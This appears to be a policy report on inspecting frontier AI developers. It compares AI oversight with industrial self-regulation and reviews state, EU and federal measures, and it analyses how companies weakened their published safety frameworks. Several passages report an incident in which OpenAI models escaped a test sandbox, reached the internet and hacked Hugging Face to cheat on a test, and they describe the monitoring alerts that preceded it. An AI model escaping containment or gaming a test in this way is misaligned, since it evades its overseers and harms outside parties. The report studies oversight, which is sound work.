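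The workplace programme also uses peers. Trained employees of member companies help OSHA review applications and annual self-assessments, and OSHA describes this arrangement as the backbone of VPP. These reviewers have much less leverage than INPO's teams, because a workplace that does badly mainly risks losing an honour and going back to ordinary inspections.

### Neighbours and unions

Local communities can also make firms do more than the law requires. For *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Regulation had forced all of them to cut pollution substantially. Some had gone further, depending on managers' attitudes and on pressure from neighbours and environmental groups. Managers spoke of needing a "social licence" to operate as well as a legal one.

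For example, a pulp mill can stink without breaking its permit, but some mills spent money on reducing the smell because neighbours complained. The neighbours could check the result every day at no cost, and could make it harder for a mill to get permission to expand. They would have been much less able to detect a colourless chemical in the river or a skipped maintenance check. Fourteen mills are too few for precise estimates, and regulators also oversaw all of them.

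Workers can see far more than neighbours, and unions make it easier for them to use what they know. Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, found that inspectors were more likely to visit unionised workplaces than similar non-union ones, inspected them more thoroughly and imposed higher penalties. A union can explain to workers how to file a complaint, accompany the inspector and protect a member who speaks up. This may be why OSHA's press releases had their largest effects where unions were common.

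A workplace with a union could join VPP, a voluntary programme, only with the union's support, according to *OSHA Voluntary Protection Program*. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States now belong to a union. Unions also guard better against hazards that injure their members than against those that mainly harm people outside the plant.

### Outsiders who can see the work

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who carried out the Responsible Care study with Lenox, lists three things that effective voluntary programmes tend to share: pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, a clear and impartial check on whether members comply, and a way to revise the rules as the programme grows. INPO had all three. The early Responsible Care programme held many meetings where members could share advice, but it had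 no impartial check and put almost no pressure on companies that ignored that advice.

Judging by the paper mills, an outside check can be informal if the problem is easy to notice, as a smell is. Most internal safety processes are hidden, so an outsider needs access and expertise to check them. The outsider also needs some way to penalise the firm for a bad result, whether through a regulator, an insurer or a customer who can go elsewhere. AI developers care about their reputations too, but the public cannot directly observe a badly run model test.

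None of these programmes clearly succeeded without any outside check. Responsible Care came closest, since it appears to have reduced accidents before certification was introduced and without penalties from the association. But OSHA and the EPA could still inspect the plants, and explosions are hard to hide. The self-reporting firms that improved while receiving fewer regulatory visits already had good records and could still expect some visits.

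Some firms may still keep their promises for years in a programme that nobody checks, but researchers would rarely find out. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. They wrote that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

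## Who can inspect a frontier AI developer

In January 2026 a California law began requiring AI developers to report on their safety work, though less strictly than chemical plants must report their emissions. The European Union began enforcing a stronger law in August. Some developers have also let outsiders in voluntarily. As of December 2026, the main outside checks are these:

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can do | Basis |
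|---|---|---|---|
| California officials | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, tips from employees | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Law in force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Documents it requests, and the model itself | Fine a company up to 3% of turnover, or restrict its access to the market | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before and after release, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Give feedback | Voluntary agreements |
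| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Whatever Anthropic has agreed to | Voluntary commitment |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | Report to a committee of its board | Voluntary pledge |

Officials with the most legal power over a company see mainly its documents and models, and the outsiders who observe it most closely have no legal power over it. No law yet gives anyone the job of a full inspector, who would watch staff run the safety tests, read the raw results and follow the decision about release.

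### California's law and its missing audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

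A framework in California therefore has a legal status similar to a meat plant's hazard plan. The company chooses its own limits and can loosen them if it explains why. But unlike at a meat plant, no inspector comes every shift to read the records. California's attorney general can investigate only after someone suspects a violation.

The fine is also small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a round of tests and launching a model earlier. A single $1 million penalty would not outweigh that saving, even if the state were certain to find out. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity might cost the developer more than the fine, as it apparently did for employers named in OSHA's press releases.

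*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind California's law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The state already trusts companies in this way, but Ziosi and colleagues conclude that it still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

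A July 2026 incident exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether this or any other incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A July 2025 draft also counted financial or property damage. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosures by companies.

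Employees could fill some of the gap by reporting problems, as they do for OSHA. SB 53 protects some workers who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. But late amendments limited its special protections to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer on another team who notices that colleagues skipped a test has less protection. A tip also achieves less than one to OSHA, because California has no inspectors to send to the developer.

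SB 53 nearly included regular outside audits. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, with third-party audits and a new state agency, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes July 2025 amendments to the narrower successor bill that added an annual third-party audit of whether each large developer was complying with its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

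The audit requirement was gone by the time Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. Tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July version, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators made changes. Industry opposition is the most likely reason the requirement was dropped, though it was also easy for supporters to give up because it would not have taken effect until 2030.

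### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and argues that this is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and that office could in time build the expertise an inspector needs.

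With similar laws in three states, a developer answers to more officials, but all of them rely largely on the company's own documents. If the company tests carelessly but reports the results honestly, all three states will receive the same reassuring results.

In September 2026, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would subject one company to outside scrutiny without waiting for a general law.

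### Documents and model tests in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have the strictest duties. They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

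The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, all to providers of general-purpose models. It also asked those with systemic-risk models about their extra duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready, after being very cooperative before.

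A developer can be fined for refusing to answer a request for documents or for answering falsely, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could expose a lie. But a request for documents is not an inspection, because the answer may not show how thoroughly the developer tested its model. Suppose the office asks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer sends a report saying it can't. The report could look the same, and be entirely truthful, whether staff spent three weeks or one afternoon trying to draw out the ability.

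An evaluation gives officials more evidence, because they can test the model themselves. Under the AI Act, they can request the source code and access to the model through an API or other technical means. They can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed would be good evidence that the developer's testing was poor.

A good result is harder to interpret, because a model that passes the EU's tests may come from a developer that skipped its own, just as a ham can test clean for *Listeria* even if nobody scrubbed the slicer. The Act's rules on evaluation cover access to the model, but don't provide for officials to watch staff at work in the developer's offices. An EU evaluation therefore meets only part of the definition of an inspection, since officials can examine the model directly but still depend largely on documents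 to learn how the company made it.

The unit that will do the evaluations has 36 staff, Stan reported just before the powers took effect. If they were split equally among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks METR had counted by December 2025, each developer would get three people. Outside experts could help, but three people could not follow every model a large developer trains, let alone every test.

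The size of the possible fines partly makes up for this. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If it could save €5 million by skipping some tests, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost it €6 million on average.

Few violations would bring the maximum fine, and regulators often hesitate to use their heaviest penalties. But the AI Office can choose a smaller fine, an option the US Department of Agriculture lacked at the Boar's Head plant. The Office's first few decisions will probably matter a lot, because developers don't yet know how it will use these powers.

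### Voluntary checks in Washington

The US government also tests models, but only with the developers' agreement. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the center's predecessor in 2024. Government staff can evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do.

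This access may be as good as the EU's, and it comes earlier than most outsiders' access. But the center can't fine a company or stop a release, and a developer that dislikes the findings could decline to take part next time.

The rules for these reviews are also hard for outsiders to see. President Donald Trump signed an order in June 2026 that required a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August. Officials finished it on time but would not comment on whether they planned to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September a group of organisations asked the president to release it and objected to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the details of a weapons test secret, but OSHA's fines changed the conduct of neighbouring firms mainly when the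 agency publicised them. Other AI developers similarly have little to learn from a poor review if they don't know which developer received it.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should have:

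- controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The outside auditor is the most important addition, because an auditor who checks whether controls work is closer to an inspector than one who only tests a finished model, but the auditor reports to the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a similar summary of its terms.

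The accord starts out stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no independent certification for roughly its first 15 years. It is much weaker than the nuclear industry's peer inspections, which relied on a regulator that could shut down a reactor. If an AI company's board ignores its auditor, the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to respond.

### Evaluators who work inside Anthropic

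In an essay in autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

Of all the checks now in place, embedded evaluators come closest to an OSHA officer inspecting a shop floor. Depending on what their access includes, they could catch lapses that document requests and model tests would miss. They could notice that a test started late, that staff left out a difficult part of it, or that someone objected to a release and was overruled. They could also watch for months, which would make it hard for the company to stage good behavior for them.

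It is also the easiest for the company to end. No law requires Anthropic to keep its evaluators, give them the documents they want or act on what they find. Amodei argues that good practices spread because job candidates and customers favour the companies that adopt them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The same pressure might discourage Anthropic from dropping the evaluators, if people outside the company would notice.

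Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't think voluntary action is enough and wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial reason to support such a law, because it would make rivals bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted. The proposal could still be sound, but legislators may want advice from outside the company on how much access the evaluators need.

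### California's plans for mandatory evaluators

California is closer than any other American state to making such access compulsory. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for it. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

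These laws deal with who is fit to inspect a developer. Newsom then asked officials to study whether developers should have to admit inspectors. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September, gave officials until mid-November to advise on four possible requirements for large developers: hosting a verification organisation on site for periodic audits, having their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified, building an emergency off switch that a verifier would keep checking, and reporting more kinds of loss-of-control incident. For the new laws, the order also requires officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the first steps under the auditor law by 1 December 2027.

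Newsom's AI safety recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than existing law in almost every respect. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

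On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies, according to Washenko (2026), *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

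The requirement to assess models before internal use would cover important dangers that a rule applied only at release could miss. For example, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

The bill also has the state assign evaluators, which removes one way for a developer to get a lenient one. How well this works will depend partly on who pays the evaluators, how long they stay at one company and whether anyone acts on their reports. Emergency orders are useful when a model is out of control, but an evaluator is much more likely to find a late test or a missing record. Inspectors at Boar's Head had no step between writing up a problem and ordering a shutdown. SB 53's fines could provide that step for AI developers, if the attorney general acts on evaluators' reports.

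Legislators have just received the bill and may change it heavily, as they did with SB 53. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so embedded evaluators would probably not be required until 2028 at the earliest, unless legislators treat the bill as urgent.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could go further than California or stop the state from acting. The draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

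Two compulsory audits a year would come much closer to real inspection than current law does, but they would fall well short of the evaluators in California's bill, because a developer could prepare for each audit and relax afterwards. Whether the federal draft would strengthen oversight therefore depends on what California would have done during the three-year freeze.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records that staff make during the work. An auditor who arrives in June can check a test from February only if someone kept the results, the settings and the reasons for any shortcuts. OSHA gave up this kind of evidence when it stopped requiring employers to record the weekly press test.

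Neither party has yet turned its concern about AI into a law that requires inspection. Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October, Democrats proposed more plans, including a draft House bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would give developers another reason to keep up their safety tests, but a court can usually act only after someone has been hurt.

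### Cost, secrecy, expertise and independence

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Cost is probably the least serious pitfall for the largest companies. If ten embedded evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, the total of $5 million would be 5% of the research budget of a company that just met California's proposed $100 million threshold, but 0.05% for a company that spent $10 billion. A threshold therefore protects small developers well.

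If evaluators had to approve every release, a slow review might hold up a valuable product for weeks, and that delay could cost more than salaries. Evaluators without a veto could still watch the tests as staff run them and report any problems, while the company kept to its own schedule.

A state that doesn't know which safety tests work could learn a lot by sending inspectors to watch them. SB 53's supporters defended its reporting rules on similar grounds. Some critics argue that there is too little evidence about AI's risks to justify regulation, and that early rules could hold back innovation, but this is a stronger argument against detailed safety standards than against inspection.

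Secrecy is a more serious problem. A developer's model weights and training methods are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and each additional person with access could leak them or be tricked by a hacker. SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Embedded evaluators could reduce the risk of leaks and hacks, but not eliminate it, by working on the company's own computers under the same security rules as employees. They would rarely need a copy of the weights.

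Companies can also use secrecy to protect themselves from embarrassment. A sensible rule would keep hazardous details confidential, such as how a model answered questions about a virus, but let the public learn whether a company tested the model late or released it before the results were in.

A shortage of experts led California's legislators to delay the audits in the SB 53 draft until 2030, and it is one reason to worry about the size of the EU's unit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that researchers also still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still not know whether the model was safe.

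Much of checking a safety process takes less expertise than judging a model. Ordinary records could reveal a fault, as they could at the Peanut Corporation of America. A competent auditor could compare the date of each test with the date of release, check whether results above a threshold led to the promised safeguards, and ask to see tests that staff had started but not reported. A few specialists could then concentrate on whether the tests were any good. Waiting for more AI auditors may not work, because few people will train for the job until someone has to hire them.

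The same shortage makes independence difficult. Many of the people who know enough to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or may want to, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it. In the small group behind *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic since finishing their part of the work, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that their work was biased, and experience at a company can make someone a better inspector.

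Being paid by the company they inspect creates the same problem more directly. Auditors in Gujarat reported falsely for the factories that paid them. California could assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund, and forbid them to join a company they had recently inspected. Long postings could also make evaluators fond of their colleagues and less attentive. Repeat visits seem to dull restaurant inspectors' attention in the same way. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but each new one would need time to learn how the company works, and competitors might object to someone arriving with a year's knowledge of a rival.

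## Whether AI safety frameworks have held so far

For most of the time since Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, nobody outside an AI developer had legal power to check its safety work. The history of these frameworks is therefore some evidence of how safety processes fare without inspection. The written promises are much easier to study than the work itself, because researchers can compare successive published versions.

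### How companies changed their commitments

Zhu made this comparison for the twelve developers that had published frameworks, seven of which had revised them at least once by September 2026. Zhu split each framework into commitments, such as a promise to test a model every three months, and looked for each one in the next version. A change counts as material if it affects, for example, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how firmly the company promises or what happens after a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise at the same strength is not.

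The study covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Excluding those changes lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, the share of material changes that weakened the frameworks falls to about 48%. What happened to the older commitments is more relevant to decay, though. Of the roughly 537 that companies could have kept, they left about 43% materially unchanged, weakened or removed 43%, and strengthened 14%.

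The pattern varied a lot between revisions:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Company's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | Itemised changelog |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Blog post |
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Itemised changelog |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Blog post |
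| Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Itemised changelog |
| Meta, 2025 to April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Itemised changelog |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |

These counts give minor and major promises equal weight. Meta's revision looks the most generous in the table, but it also changed the company's response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Meta disclosed in its changelog.

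### Changes that companies did not point out

Zhu also checked whether companies told readers what they had changed. Under the strict standard, a change is silent unless a reader would learn from the company's account alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, a change is silent only if the account doesn't point to it at all.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision removed a figure from one of its definitions of dangerous capabilities. The old framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version dropped the figure and referred to "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions, so readers would know to check them, but it didn't mention that it had removed the figure. The change is therefore silent under the strict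 standard but not the lenient one.

One change in OpenAI's April 2025 revision is silent under both standards. In the earlier version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. The new version leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and the changelog's twelve items do not include this change.

Companies published some account for 392 of the material changes, including additions. Of these, 64% were silent by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. The difference, about a third, consists of changes where the company named the general area and left readers to find the details. California's SB 53 has required a published justification for material changes since January 2026, but the share that were silent by the strict standard was 60% for revisions before that date and 67% afterwards. With only three revisions before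 and five after, this doesn't prove that the law had no effect.

Under the strict standard, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about the measures they have added.

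Sometimes the version number doesn't change either. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file, also numbered 1.1, so readers who had saved the original could not tell from the number that it had changed. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, and the replacement covered only those that exceeded them.

The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu independently coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputes. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was too low by the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were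 about how to distinguish announced changes from partly announced ones. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Another weakness is that Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude, but anyone can use the released data to repeat the work with human coders.

### How much the frameworks promised to begin with

A commitment that is already vague cannot weaken much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

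This may be partly because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers fell well short of what their competitors had already promised. The gap was widest for governance, which needs no new science. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most didn't describe a senior executive responsible for risk.

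Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes the commitments hard to break. The scores measure what the documents contained in 2025, not whether developers followed them or did careful work that they never wrote down.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic weakened its 2023 commitment to pause in two stages.

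In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy so that it could carry on when a model needed stronger safeguards that the company couldn't put in place immediately. It would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. The new policy still required a pause in training if a model under development became too capable for the security around it.

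In May 2025 Anthropic activated its next safety level, ASL-3. The same month, it revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic described the revision as minor and published a copy of the policy with every change marked, but the exclusion made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It promises much less if a rival is close behind. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, on which the company grades its own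 progress, and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company on its own might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

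Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The latter view goes too far, because Anthropic had kept some expensive promises. It says the old policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in 2025. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is costly, and Anthropic dropped its commitment before it ever led to a pause the company didn't want.

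Anthropic explained the end of the pause commitment in an account of more than 14,000 words. But 27 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent, even under the lenient standard. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Later revisions were smaller, and some gave outsiders more influence. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

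### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI has revised its main framework only once, but almost all the changes to existing commitments weakened them. One lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI announced that change, but not a footnote saying that a model derived from a less dangerous one would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

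Google DeepMind loosened its framework and then partly tightened it. In September 2025 it replaced the names of three oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". It had also said it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, but now said only that it might. Like OpenAI, it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. Its next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

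xAI has published five versions of its framework without any account of what changed. In the December 2025 version, its test for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. This was a low bar, but an outsider could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk that contain no number.

Five of the twelve developers, including Amazon and Nvidia, had never issued a revised safety framework. Their written commitments are therefore unchanged, but that doesn't show that the companies follow them.

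### Late reports and outside scores

It is much harder to find out whether companies do what their frameworks say. Outsiders can check only a few routines. One is publishing a safety report with each major model, which leading developers promised the White House in 2023. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its first model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. It also finished its draft framework that month, after promising to do so by May.

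These lapses are more like running the press test late than skipping it. People had to decide whether to use the models before seeing the evidence, though the lapses don't show that the companies failed to test them. The problem is probably worse than these lapses suggest in routines that produce nothing the public is waiting for.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping all eight of the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Some of those low scores may therefore reflect secrecy rather than neglect, which a regulator with access could check.

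Other ratings are also low. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company got better than a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral grader. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions between editions, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

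Whether a company has followed its safety framework can depend on how the company worded it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. This was the first public accusation under the law, and OpenAI disagreed with it. The dispute was over an ambiguous passage, which could be read as requiring the safeguards for any model with strong hacking abilities, or only for one that could also work independently for long periods. California's attorney general would not tell Fortune (2026) whether the state was investigating.

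### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company's published report gives an unusually detailed account of a safety process failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw models communicating in unintended ways and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

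The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. It therefore identified itself as the source about a week after the attack, more than three weeks after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

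OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, but the alert didn't lead anyone to stop the test. The safety process at the Peanut Corporation of America also failed after detection, when positive salmonella tests no longer stopped shipments. OpenAI's staff, however, seem to have misjudged the danger rather than ignored it.

Regulators learned about the incident when the public did. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that an incident without actual harm must be reported only if a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which may be impossible to establish before an investigation. State attorneys general asked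 for OpenAI's internal records two weeks after the company disclosed the incident (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI also invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They received about 1,300 records of what the models had done, including their written reasoning, which is far more than any regulator is known to have seen by then. But OpenAI restricted them to a few weeks ending on 13 July, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had been effective or how well it had responded. The investigation could therefore reveal very little about the company's safety process, although it could explain a great deal about the models.

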